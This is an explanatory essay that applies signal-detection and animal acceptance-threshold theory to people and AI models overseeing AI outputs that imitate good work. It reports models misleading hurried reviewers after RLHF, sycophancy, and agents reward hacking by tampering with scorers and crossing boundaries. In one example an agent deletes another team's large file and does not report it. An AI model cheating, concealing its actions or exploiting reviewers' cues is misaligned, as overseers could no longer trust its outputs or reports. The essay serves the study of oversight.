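# Acceptance thresholds for overseeing AI models that imitate the signs of good work

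## The overseer's decision and its two errors

An acceptance threshold is how good something must look before a judge who cannot check it directly will accept it. Biologists developed a theory of these thresholds for animals. A guard bee, for example, has to admit nestmates and turn away robbers from other colonies, and the two can be hard to tell apart. People who oversee AI models make the same kind of decision whenever they accept or reject an output based on how it looks.

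In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put people in this position. They hired 35 native English speakers on Upwork, a freelancing site, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each reviewer saw a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), a question about it and two possible answers, along with the answer a language model had chosen and its argument for that answer. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the passage alone takes longer than that at an ordinary speed, so a reviewer has to skim and rely on signs such as whether the argument is fluent and confident and seems to quote the passage.

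### Cues, thresholds and errors

Each of those features is a *cue*, something observable in an output that the judge uses to guess a quality they cannot see. Here the hidden quality is correctness, which three to five other people had settled beforehand with no time limit. A quotation that the reviewer can find in the passage is a better cue than a confident tone, though it takes longer to check.

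Suppose the reviewer combines the cues into one overall impression of how likely the answer is to be right. The *acceptance threshold* is the value above which they accept the answer, so with a stricter threshold they accept fewer answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers stated their confidence in the model's answer as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers set the threshold by counting anything above 50% as acceptance. If the researchers had counted only 100%, the same impressions could only have led to fewer acceptances, of right answers as well as wrong ones.

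An *acceptance error* is accepting a bad output, and a *rejection error* is rejecting or flagging a good one. In the experiment, both errors cost a reviewer the same amount, because any correct judgment earned $3 and any incorrect one earned $1.50. Equal costs are unusual, since an engineer who accepts faulty code may lose far more than one who sends good code back for another review.

Papers on this subject often use "false positive" instead, but they disagree about what it means. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the reviewer takes to be correct, which is an acceptance error. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use it for an honest output that a detector classes as deceptive, which is a rejection error. Both usages are correct, because "positive" means whatever the test is looking for, but a reader who carries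 a figure from one paper to the other will mistake one error rate for the other. In biology, *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, a study of birds that find other species' eggs in their nests, uses "Type I error" for rejecting one's own egg and "Type II error" for accepting the parasite's. The *catch rate* of an automated detector is the share of bad outputs that it flags, which equals one minus the acceptance error rate.

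### Telling good from bad

Good answers tend to leave a stronger impression than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discriminability*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart they are:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}}{\sigma}$$

The two μ's are the average cue values of good and of bad outputs, and σ is the standard deviation, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be the same for both groups, along with a bell-shaped distribution for each. Nobody can observe a reviewer's impressions, but d′ can still be worked out from their decisions:

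$$d' = z(\text{share of good outputs accepted}) - z(\text{share of bad outputs accepted})$$

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) compares two people trying to recognise faces, and the numbers carry over directly to two reviewers who each see equally many good and bad answers. The first accepts 84% of the good answers and 16% of the bad ones. The second accepts 98% of the good and 50% of the bad. The first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, but d′ is about 2.0 for both. They distinguish good answers from bad equally well, and the second has set the threshold about one standard deviation lower. Asking the second reviewer to be stricter should therefore be enough to bring them level with the first, without teaching them to read more closely.

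As long as the two groups overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Plotting the pair of rates for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under that curve is another common measure of discriminability. One error rate on its own is weak evidence of how well a reviewer discriminates, since a reviewer who rejects everything never makes an acceptance error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, similarly argues that a test rewards suspicion if it counts only the mistakes a candidate catches. It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the mistakes and scoring the candidate for leaving them alone.

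The *base rate* is the share of bad outputs among those the overseer reviews. Suppose the first reviewer above sees 100 answers, half of them bad. They accept 42 good answers and 8 bad ones, so about one accepted answer in six is wrong. If only 10 of the 100 are bad, the same reviewer with the same threshold accepts about 76 good answers and 2 bad ones, so an accepted answer is much less likely to be wrong. But they reject about 14 good answers and only 8 bad ones, so most of the answers they reject are good. A threshold that suits one base rate can therefore be too strict or too lenient at another. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who take advice from an AI system, reaches a compatible result. It finds that a neutral attitude works best when the person and the system are about equally accurate, and a readiness to accept works better when the system is more accurate.

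### Mimics and training on approval

A *mimic* is a bad output, or an undesirable animal, that carries the cues of a good one, such as a wrong answer with a confident tone and an apt-looking quotation. The word implies no intention, so Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, can apply it to pathogens whose chemical cues overlap with those of the body's own cells. In their example, an immune response can make either error, attacking the body if its threshold is too strict or letting the infection through if it is too lenient.

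Some mimics arise by chance, and others may come from the way developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a *KL penalty*, which penalises the model more the further its behaviour moves from that of a reference model. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people with little time approve of some things that are wrong, so any cue that sways the reviewer can earn reward whether or not the answer is correct.

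*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user when accuracy or sound judgment does not warrant it, is the best-known behaviour that researchers trace to this kind of training. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. They found that 94.3% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Most included agreement with a user's mistaken claim, while fewer included softened feedback or a reassuring tone. The disagreement affects measurement too. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that looks at validation and framing in personal advice. Like most recent researchers, Ye and colleagues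 treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume no motive behind it.

### From weights and faces to nests and hives

The measures above come from *signal detection theory*, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence. Wixted traces its central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation, such as the heaviness of a weight, varies at random from one trial to the next. On that view, a person who occasionally judges the lighter of two weights to be the heavier does so because it felt heavier on that trial, not because they are guessing. The frequency of such mistakes shows how far apart the two sensations are on average. In the early 1950s psychologists and statisticians extended the method to cases where a judge considers one item at a time and has to answer yes or no. The overseer makes this kind of decision, which requires a threshold for how strong an impression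 must be to get a yes.

In 1989, H. Kern Reeve applied the idea to animal behaviour with a set of models of how animals should accept or reject members of their own species. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review Reeve co-wrote, describes the problem common to such models. The cues of desirable and undesirable individuals overlap, so reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. The best threshold maximises the animal's expected fitness. It depends on how often the animal meets each kind of individual, how accepting or rejecting each kind affects its fitness, and how those effects combine.

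Reeve wrote six models because these quantities combine differently in different situations. A guard at a nest can accept any number of arrivals, but a female searching for a single mate accepts only once, so a mistake uses up her whole choice. Liebert and Starks note that the threshold should always be stricter when accepting the wrong individual does more harm, whereas the effect of how often the animal meets each kind of individual depends on whether it is guarding or searching. An overseer who reviews one output after another looks more like the guard, while someone who has a model write several answers and keeps one looks more like the searcher.

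### Human oversight as signal detection

Researchers have only recently applied the same theory to the oversight of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that calls for human oversight usually don't specify what it should consist of. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight requires the overseer to detect errors reliably, which depends on two separate things. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can detect errors, and corresponds to discriminability. *Response bias* is the overseer's tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one, and corresponds to the threshold. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either.

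Langer and colleagues use "errors" to mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Inaccuracy is the simpler case, because an overseer can't be right or wrong about whether an output is unfair until someone chooses a standard of fairness. The scheme doesn't cover outputs that training has shaped to look right. An inaccurate diagnosis or a biased decision may be hard to spot, but nothing in the scheme makes such errors harder to spot over time.

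Later work suggests that separating sensitivity from response bias is useful in practice. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a system that gives analysts a recommendation can change how much evidence they ask for before they decide, while a system organised around hypotheses leaves their thresholds close to what they are without AI. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* applies the same two measures to people who judge whether claims are true, and finds that differences in their acceptance thresholds account for a considerable part of the variation in who believes false claims. None of the 15 personal characteristics in the study reliably predicted a person's threshold. If that holds for overseers, an organisation would have to measure how strict its reviewers are rather than infer it from such characteristics.

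AI overseers have thresholds too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with a more or less detailed account of how it had been checked, or with none. Detailed accounts made the overseers stricter. When the customer reviews used as evidence did not name the restaurant, the overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations that had no account and 60% of those that had a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but d′ stayed at roughly 2.4 to 2.7, so the overseers had not become worse at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones. (Chen and colleagues give stricter overseers a more negative bias score, whereas in *Beyond AI advice* a negative score means a readiness to accept.) The effect varied widely between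 models. One open-weight model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Anthropic models changed much less.

This result does not show that AI overseers are hard to fool. The overseers could always see the review that exposed each mistake, and they caught at least 99% of the mistakes at every level of detail, which left almost no room for d′ to fall. Chen and colleagues say that concealed errors are a different question, and those are closer to what a reviewer faces when checking a long passage in three minutes.

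Nobody appears to have published an application of Reeve's models to AI models that learn from their overseers' approval. Applying them this way is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. Natural selection shaped the guard bee's threshold over many generations, whereas an overseer's comes from instructions, incentives and habit. An AI model in training can also adjust to its judge far faster than a parasite evolves. Scharf and colleagues think Reeve's models need extending even for animals, to cover manipulation and counter-manipulation between the two sides. Whether the inference holds depends on how thresholds behave as the mimic improves, both in animals and in AI oversight, where the evidence concerns sycophancy, fooled judges and detectors that developers use in training.

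## Calculating the best acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory combines the harm done by each of the two errors, the base rate and d′ into one rule for setting the threshold. Under this rule, once mimics improve beyond a certain point, an overseer should accept almost everything or reject almost everything.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Suppose a share *p* of the outputs an overseer sees are good, so the base rate of bad ones is 1 − *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a good output rather than rejecting it, and *C* the loss from accepting a bad output rather than rejecting it. Because *B* compares accepting with rejecting, it already includes whatever the overseer loses by rejecting good work. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, *B* and *C* were both $1.50, the extra pay for a correct judgment.

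After seeing the cue, the overseer thinks the output is good with probability *q*. Compared with rejecting, accepting gains *B* with probability *q* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *q*. Accepting is therefore better when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as

$$q > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If the harm from accepting a bad output equals the benefit from accepting a good one, the overseer should accept any output that is more likely to be good than bad. Wen and colleagues applied the same cut-off to their reviewers' stated confidence. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the overseer should be more than 95% sure that an output is good before accepting it.

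The probability *q* depends on both the base rate and the cue, and Bayes' rule separates the two. The odds that the output is good, once the overseer has seen a cue of value *x*, are the odds beforehand, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often good outputs produce that cue value than bad ones do. The overseer should then accept when

$$\frac{f_{\text{good}}(x)}{f_{\text{bad}}(x)} > \beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)\,C}{p\,B}$$

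where the *f*'s are the probability densities of the cue among good and bad outputs. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, give the same rule for an animal that has to decide whether to run from a possible predator, and trace it to a 1966 book by Green and Swets.

β compares what an overseer would lose on bad outputs with what they would gain on good ones if they accepted everything unseen. When β is below 1, accepting everything is better than rejecting everything, and when β is above 1 the opposite is true. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so the overseer doesn't have to put a price on either error. Ord, King and Young (2011), in *Contrasting Theory with the Empirical Data of Species Recognition*, make a similar point about Reeve's models, which they used to predict when animals should respond to members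 of other species. The ratios between the parameters shaped their predictions, while the exact values mattered little.

A formula for the threshold itself requires an assumption about how the cue varies. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, averaging 0 for bad outputs and d′ for good ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then d′*x* − d′²/2, and setting it equal to ln β gives the best threshold:

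$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term raises the threshold when β is above 1 and lowers it when β is below 1. This shift grows as d′ shrinks, because a weak cue changes the odds only slightly, so only an extreme value can overturn the choice that the base rate and the consequences of errors already favour.

### What happens as mimics improve

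As mimics get better, d′ falls. The table shows the best threshold and the resulting errors as d′ falls from 2 to 1, for three values of β. If half of all outputs are bad, a β of 10 means that the harm from accepting a bad output is ten times the benefit from accepting a good one. If the harm and the benefit are equal, a β of 0.1 means that about 9% of outputs are bad.

| β | d′ | Best threshold | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted | Share of possible gain |
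|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.80 | 96% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.80 | 0.3% | 96% | 1% |

The last column shows how much the overseer's judgment improves on ignoring the cue and either accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is better. That blanket policy scores 0%, and always being right scores 100%.

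At β = 1 the overseer makes more errors of both kinds but keeps more than half the value of judging. At β = 10 the overseer comes to reject nearly all outputs, including good ones, and at β = 0.1 they accept nearly all outputs. At both of these extremes, judging adds only about 1% of what a perfect judge would add. If d′ fell further, to 0.5, the best rule at β = 10 would reject more than 99.99% of good outputs.

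At β = 10, acceptance errors fall from 1.6% to 0.3% as the mimics improve, because the overseer becomes so strict. An organisation that tracked only the bad outputs it accepted could mistake this for better oversight, even though its oversight had become nearly useless.

The best threshold doesn't always move steadily towards its extreme. If good outputs stay where they are on the scale while bad ones move up towards them, the best threshold at β = 10 rises throughout. At β = 0.1, it rises until d′ has fallen to about 2.1 and then falls, so from that point the overseer does better by becoming more lenient. An overseer who is right to become stricter when the mimics improve slightly may therefore be wrong to become stricter still when they improve again.

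Liebert and Starks write that universal acceptance may be an animal's best rule when undesirable individuals are rare, or when accepting one does much less harm than rejecting a desirable one. They also warn against concluding that an animal which accepts everyone cannot tell the difference. Similarly, a reviewer who approves almost everything may be unable to spot bad outputs, or may spot them fairly well but face a β far below 1. The reviewer's decisions alone are weak evidence either way, because any estimate of d′ would rest on the few outputs they reject.

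### How the base rate moves the threshold

The base rate an overseer faces can differ greatly between AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, includes a score for *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using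 and finished without reporting it.

Suppose an overseer reviews finished runs from each of these agents with a d′ of 2 and loses 20 times *B* for each cheating run they accept. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions that Gray Swan did not measure.

| Agent | Runs with cheating | β | Best threshold | Good runs rejected | Cheating runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 3% | 47% |
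| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 14% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.6 | 1.76 | 41% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 33.8 | 2.76 | 78% | 0.3% |

The overseer and the penalties for errors are the same in every row, yet the best policy ranges from accepting nearly half of all cheating to rejecting more than three quarters of good work. At this ratio of penalties, β passes 1 when about 4.8% of runs involve cheating.

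Using one agent's threshold for another can cause large losses. GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 8 of 1,000 runs. With a threshold of 0.09, the overseer would accept about 4 of those and reject 28 good runs. With the threshold that suits Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overseer would reject about 770 good runs to catch 4 more cheating ones. The opposite mistake is worse. An overseer who kept GPT-6.2 Astra's threshold for Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 290 cheating runs in every 1,000, losing 20 times *B* on each.

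### Guards and searchers

So far, the overseer has judged each output once and moved on, as the guard does in Reeve's simplest model. In the notation used here, the guard's total payoff is

$$W(t) = n_g B\,A_g(t) - n_b C\,A_b(t) + \text{constant}$$

where *n*<sub>g</sub> and *n*<sub>b</sub> are the numbers of good and bad arrivals, and *A*<sub>g</sub>(*t*) and *A*<sub>b</sub>(*t*) are the shares of each that a guard with threshold *t* accepts. The best threshold is where a small change in *t* no longer alters the payoff. There the likelihood ratio equals *n*<sub>b</sub>*C*/*n*<sub>g</sub>*B*, which is β again.

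A searcher wants only one candidate and can replace any that they reject. Ord and colleagues restate Reeve's "search-and-settle" model, which in the same notation becomes

$$W(t) = \frac{p B\,A_g(t) - (1-p)\,C\,A_b(t) - s}{p\,A_g(t) + (1-p)\,A_b(t)}$$

Here *s* is what the searcher gives up to find and judge one candidate. The denominator is the chance that the searcher accepts any given candidate, so dividing by it accounts for all the candidates they go through before accepting one. *B* is now what the searcher gains by keeping a good candidate, and *C* is what they lose by keeping a bad one.

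Setting the derivative to zero gives a stopping rule. The searcher should accept a candidate when

$$qB - (1-q)\,C \;\geq\; W^*$$

where *W*\* is the value of continuing to search with the best possible threshold. Rejecting is worth nothing to a guard, but to a searcher it is worth *W*\*, the prospect of something better. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the searcher replaces β with

$$\beta_{\text{search}} = \frac{(1-p)\,(C + W^*)}{p\,(B - W^*)}$$

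so whenever searching is worthwhile, a searcher should be stricter than a guard who faces the same candidates. *W*\* is the value at which the expected improvement from one more candidate just covers the cost *s*.

The two respond differently to the base rate. The next table uses *B* = *C* = 1, d′ = 2 and a cost of 0.1 per candidate.

| Share of bad candidates | Guard's best threshold | Searcher's best threshold | Value of searching, *W*\* |
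|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.26 | −0.68 |

The guard becomes steadily stricter as bad candidates become more common. The searcher becomes stricter at first and then more lenient, because there is less to gain from waiting for another candidate when most of those remaining are bad. In the bottom row, the searcher expects to lose overall and would do better not to start, so the figure applies only to a searcher who has to accept a candidate.

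A burdensome search can remove the threshold. In Ord and colleagues' version, a male loses nothing by courting a female of the wrong species, and he should court every female he meets once searching becomes burdensome enough. Their territorial animals, which follow the guard model, can instead end up ignoring every rival when defending the territory is too burdensome.

McNamara and Trimmer found a similar reversal in an animal that makes the same decision repeatedly. The animal has to build up reserves before it can reproduce. In each period it can forage, which adds one unit to its reserves but kills it if a predator is present, or run, which avoids the predator but uses up one unit. Let *a* be the probability that it runs and survives the period, and *b* the probability that it forages and survives. Its chance θ of ever getting one unit ahead satisfies

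$$\theta = b + a\,\theta^2$$

because an animal that runs is one unit further behind and then has to gain two. McNamara and Trimmer looked for the threshold that maximises θ, with signals of danger that had a d′ of 2. The standard rule with fixed payoffs predicts that the animal should run more readily as predators become more common. But when predators were the only cause of death in the model, the animal did better by becoming bolder. Running only postponed the foraging it needed to do, and it would have to do that foraging among the same predators. When the animal could also die of other causes, the best policy became more cautious at first and then bolder.

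The likelihood-ratio rule still holds in this model, but the payoffs in it depend on the base rate. McNamara and Trimmer note that Reeve had already recognized that a change in the base rate could move the threshold either way, and that later researchers largely overlooked this. The base rate's effect on payoffs matters when an overseer sends rejected work back to the same agent. If that agent's next attempt is as likely to be bad as the rejected one, rejecting gains less than a calculation for a single output would suggest.

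### Drawing several outputs and keeping one

A searcher can ask a model for answers one at a time until one seems good enough, or ask for a fixed number and keep the best-looking. Biologists have compared the same two strategies in females choosing a mate. Wiegmann explains in *Mate choice decisions by searchers* that Janetos distinguished them in 1980. A female using a "best-of-*n*" strategy samples *n* males and mates with the best, while one using a fixed threshold mates with the first male who exceeds it.

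In the middle row of the table above, where half the candidates are bad, a searcher with a threshold of 1.64 looks at 2.9 candidates on average and ends up with a bad one about 7% of the time. Someone who draws three and keeps the one with the highest cue value ends up with a bad one about 18% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the one case in eight in which all three are bad and they have to keep one anyway. With these costs, no fixed number of draws does as well as the threshold. But drawing candidates all at once saves time, and the overseer can avoid most of the problem by rejecting the whole batch when even the best candidate falls below a threshold.

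Both calculations treat every draw as independent, which is doubtful when one model answers the same question repeatedly. A model that misreads a question on its first attempt may well misread it on the second. If so, each rejection is evidence that the next answer will be bad too, and the value of continuing the search falls with each rejection.

### How reliable the inputs are

McNamara and Trimmer point out that the theory assumes the judge knows the payoffs, the base rate and the distribution of the cue, or has evolved to behave as if it did. An overseer has to estimate all of these. Liebert and Starks doubt that anyone can calculate exact thresholds for most animals, because biologists often know neither the costs nor the shape of the distributions. They instead use the theory to predict which way a threshold should move when conditions change, and experiments are needed to test how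 well animals fit those predictions. For AI oversight too, the theory is probably more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than for calculating an exact threshold.

The cost ratio may be the hardest to estimate. If an undetected cheating run cost 1,000 times *B* instead of 20 times, the best threshold for GPT-6.2 Astra would rise from 0.09 to 2.04, and the overseer would reject about half of its good runs. The guard formula also adds up the cost of each error separately, which suits errors that do similar amounts of damage. Reeve had a separate model for cases where costs and benefits don't simply add up, and Scharf and colleagues give intruders that are usurpers or cannibals as examples. A program with a hidden security flaw could be comparable, since accepting one might undo the benefit of many good programs.

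Measured base rates are uncertain as well. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, based on scenarios that Gray Swan repeated five times each. With the costs and d′ assumed above, the best threshold could be anywhere from 0.29 to 1.26. β is below 1 at one end of that range and above 1 at the other, so the data don't show whether an overseer with no cue should accept or reject this agent's work. The rate in an overseer's own work may also differ from the rate in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios.

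Measuring a base rate also requires recognising bad outputs, which was the overseer's original difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) observes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or language models to detect reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark plants detectable opportunities to cheat in its tasks so that a program can identify cheating automatically. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to monitor agents for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Even a fairly good monitor can miss enough cases to matter. If it caught four cheating runs in five and never flagged a good one, a measured rate of 4.1% would mean a true rate of about 5.1%. In the example where *C* is 20 times *B*, that difference is enough to raise β from below 1 to above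 1.

Overseers might instead learn the base rate as they go. Scharf and colleagues suggest that animals may do this, so that an animal that meets several undesirable individuals in a row expects more of them and becomes stricter. If an overseer does this by counting every rejected output as bad, a stricter threshold produces more rejections, which look like a higher base rate and seem to justify an even stricter threshold. To avoid this, the overseer needs some outputs whose quality they have established in another way.

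The base rate can also depend on the overseer's decisions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. With *C* at 20 times *B* and a d′ of 2, the best threshold is 0.55 for a base rate of 2% and 2.38 for one of 44%. Where agents share their work, an overseer who sets *C* by looking at each output separately will be too lenient, because *C* should include the further cheating that an acceptance error encourages.

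The cue distributions are the remaining input. The simple formula for *t* assumes that good and bad outputs vary equally, so that a higher cue value is always a better sign. Ord and colleagues gave other species a slightly wider spread than the animal's own, reasoning that strangers probably come from several species. Bad outputs may likewise vary more than good ones. If their standard deviation were twice as large, with the averages still 2 apart in units of the good outputs' standard deviation, the likelihood ratio would rise to a maximum of about 3.9 and then fall as the cue value increased. An overseer with a β of 1 should then reject outputs that look extremely good as well as those that look poor, and one with a β of 10 should reject everything.

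Lehmann and Perrin (2002), in *Altruism, Dispersal, and Phenotype-Matching Kin Recognition*, criticise Reeve's model for holding both the frequency of encounters and the distributions of similarity fixed, when in nature they affect each other. They study animals that help neighbours who resemble them. When more animals leave their birthplace, residents meet more strangers, which raises the base rate, and any inherited differences between residents and strangers shrink, which lowers d′.

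An overseer who doesn't notice such a change can do worse than one who rejects every output without looking. The overseer with a β of 10 and a d′ of 2 accepts 1.6% of bad outputs. If the mimics improve by one standard deviation and the threshold stays where it was, that figure rises to 12.5%, and the losses on bad outputs are nearly three times the gains on good ones. At a β of 1, failing to adjust the threshold matters much less, because the old threshold still captures about 34% of the possible gain, against 38% for the best one. An outdated estimate of d′ therefore does the most harm to the strictest overseers, and the estimate will go out of date fastest if the mimics adapt to the threshold.

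## Threshold shifts and chemical mimicry in animals

Biologists test whether animals move their thresholds as the theory predicts by changing one of the inputs, usually how often an animal meets intruders, and counting how many desirable and undesirable individuals it then accepts. If only the threshold moves, one kind of error should fall as the other rises. If both kinds increase, the animal must have become worse at telling the two groups apart.

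### Honeybee guards and robbers

Honeybee colonies steal honey from each other when flowers produce little nectar, and a robbed colony may die. Guards at the entrance compare the smell of each arriving bee with a template of their own colony's odour and admit those that smell similar enough. Downs and Ratnieks (2000) observed guards in southern Florida for several weeks as citrus trees came into bloom and robbing fell from a high level to none. While nectar was scarce, the guards rejected almost all bees from other colonies and even some nestmates. Once nectar was plentiful, they accepted more of both. *En garde* (Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) describes these as the first field data to support Reeve's predictions.

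Guards could also admit more strangers without changing their thresholds if neighbouring colonies all collected nectar from the same trees and their odours became more alike. Downs, Ratnieks and colleagues tested this by moving workers between four colonies, some of which they had fed on odourless sugar syrup, and concluded that guards do not use food odours to recognise strangers. Converging odours would also not explain why the guards admitted more of their own nestmates.

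Couvillon and colleagues produced the change within minutes, which leaves little time for odours to converge. They worked with seven hives in Sheffield in October, when there was little nectar. They started the robbing by putting a dish of strong sugar syrup at the entrance of one hive. Its foragers recruited others, who searched the surrounding area and tried to enter five hives that stood 1 to 4 metres away. The researchers placed 960 bees, one at a time, on the entrance platforms of those five hives, some before the robbing and some from 15 minutes after it started. Each bee was a nestmate, a member of the robbing hive or a member of a seventh hive that was not robbing. An observer who did not know the bee's origin watched for three minutes and recorded a rejection if the guards stung, bit, pulled or grappled with it.

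| | Before robbing | During robbing |
|---|---|---|
| Nestmates accepted | 74% | 52% |
| Bees from other hives accepted | 59% | 30% |
| d′ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Threshold, relative to the average outsider | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Couvillon and colleagues measured the acceptance rates, and the formulas given earlier convert those rates into d′ and the threshold. The threshold rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, while d′ changed little. The researchers' own analysis is consistent with this, since it found that robbing reduced the acceptance of nestmates and outsiders by statistically similar amounts.

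Individual guards became stricter. The average number of guards at an entrance rose from 1.9 to 2.3, but the first guard to touch a bee also became less accepting, so the extra rejections did not come only from extra guards. The guards treated bees from the robbing hive about the same as bees from the hive that was not robbing. They may have been unable to tell the two apart, or it may be better to distrust all strangers when any of them are robbing.

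The experiment is much better evidence that guards move their thresholds in the right direction than that they move them by the right amount. If the guards were following the likelihood-ratio rule, their thresholds would imply a β of about 0.8 before the robbing and 1.15 during it, yet the number of fights per guard rose about twelvefold. Some of that increase reflects stricter guards starting more fights, but even if the odds of meeting an outsider had only tripled, a guard with a d′ of 0.5 should have accepted only about 6% of nestmates. The real guards accepted 52%. The true d′ could be higher, because the researchers had chilled the bees and placed them with forceps, which may have made them harder to classify than bees that fly in by themselves.

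### Reed warblers and cuckoos

The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species, such as the reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick then throws out the host's eggs and young. A warbler that accepts the cuckoo's egg loses its brood, but one that tries to remove it may throw out an egg of its own. In 1996 Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik argued that the better choice depends on how often warblers make such mistakes and how likely a nest is to contain a cuckoo egg.

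Better mimicry means that cuckoos have to be more common before rejecting eggs is worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose a warbler has four eggs, a cuckoo removes one when it lays its own, and the warbler throws out whichever egg looks oddest. Throwing out the cuckoo's egg saves the warbler's three remaining eggs, but in a nest without a cuckoo egg, the warbler loses one of its own. If the warbler always identifies the cuckoo's egg, this policy saves more eggs than it loses once cuckoos have laid in more than 25% of nests. The figure rises to 40% if the warbler chooses correctly half the time, and to 57% if it can only guess among the four eggs.

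*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) describes egg-rejection experiments at Wicken Fen in eastern England during a decline in cuckoos. Cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests there in 1985 but in only 1% in 2012. The researchers placed one resin egg in each test nest. "Non-mimetic" eggs were plain blue or pale grey with brown speckles, and "mimetic" eggs were green with green spots, like the warbler's own. At some nests, they first showed the warblers a model or stuffed adult cuckoo for five minutes. The table shows how many pairs rejected the egg.

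| | Non-mimetic egg | Mimetic egg, no cuckoo shown | Mimetic egg, cuckoo shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 23 |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 | 6 of 39 | 5 of 30 |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 | 3 of 26 | 1 of 14 |

The warblers' rejection of non-mimetic eggs fell from 74% to 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 61% and 11%, which show the same trend.) Most of the decline happened before 1997, and the later change was not statistically significant. The warblers attacked models of other enemies, jays and sparrowhawks, about as often as before, so a general loss of aggression does not explain the decline. When they rejected an egg, they were about as likely as before to remove it rather than abandon the nest, and they damaged their own eggs at a similar rate, so rejection had not obviously become more harmful to them.

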